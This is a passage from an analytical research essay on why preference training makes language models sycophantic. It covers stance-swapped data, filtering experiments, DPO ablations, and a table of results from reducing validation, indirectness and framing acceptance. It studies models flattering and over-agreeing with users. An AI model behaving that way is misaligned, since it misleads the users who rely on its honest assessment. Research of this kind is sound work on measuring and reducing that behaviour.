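Stance swaps would have had little to correct in this data. Only 4% of the conversations had more than one turn, and a text search found 11 examples in which the user corrected a fact. Chosen responses agreed with users slightly less than rejected ones, by 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1. When exactly one response endorsed the user's premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time if the premise was false and 87.3% if it was true. The labels therefore already favoured correcting users who were wrong, which is the preference that training on swapped copies would have taught.

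Filtering didn't help either, as sycophancy stayed the same after the researchers removed up to 60,000 pairs whose internal representations most resembled the change in behaviour. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect, which suggests that many pairs each contribute a little to it.

Six other training methods that contrast chosen and rejected responses had effects at least as large as DPO's. Imitating only the chosen responses produced less than half the increase. None of these experiments trained a separate reward model, although a reward model fitted to the same comparisons might learn the same ratio. The researchers tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy. They recommend choosing writers with similar sycophancy rates, for example by having a judge select responses from a large pool of models. They didn't test whether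 adding stance-swapped conversations would counteract the effect.

### Separate swaps and penalties

A defender of the method can reply that a stance swap doesn't have to cover every form of sycophancy, because developers could combine it with retold conflicts and essays of different quality, and add a penalty for each remaining behaviour. The separate directions that Vennemeyer and colleagues found suggest that these corrections needn't interfere with one another.

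Cheng and colleagues tested something close to this on Llama-3-8B, using DPO to reduce each behaviour separately and then all of them together. They took context into account by labelling the affirming response as preferred wherever people had affirmed the user. The table gives the difference from the human rate on requests for advice, in percentage points. The original model's figures cover the full set of requests, and the others cover a held-out part of it.

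| Trained to reduce | Validation | Indirectness | Accepting the framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +59 | +73 | +30 |
| Validation | −12 | +36 | +27 |
| Indirectness | +6 | −4 | +18 |
| Accepting the framing | +53 | +67 | +32 |
| All three | +38 | +11 | +19 |

The reply holds up well for validation and indirectness, which both fell sharply when the model was trained against them. Training against either one also reduced the other, so behaviours that steering can separate may still change together in training. Training against validation went too far and left the model less supportive than people.

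The results for framing are much weaker. Training against it directly had no benefit, while training against indirectness reduced it by 12 points. Targeting all three behaviours together left far more validation than targeting validation alone. Training against indirectness also increased how often the model cleared both sides of a conflict, from 68% of pairs to 75%. Separate models trained to favour particular values did better on conflicts. The best, trained to value responsibility, cleared both sides in 23% of pairs.

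These experiments trained the assistant directly, so they don't show what the same data would do to a reward model. Labelling data for a reward model would pose the same difficulty, since praise, comfort and caution are sometimes right. A fixed penalty on praise would also penalise deserved praise, and limiting the penalty to undeserved praise would require a judgement about each user's work or situation. Stance swaps take less work because a developer can reverse an opinion without making that judgement again.

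Adding more prompt swaps doesn't solve this if the labels always stay the same, because a bonus that depends only on the response cancels in every such comparison. Detecting it requires cases in which the better response changes, or a direct measurement of the behaviour in the policy's answers. Only direct measurement would have revealed the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues found, because the preference pairs themselves looked harmless.
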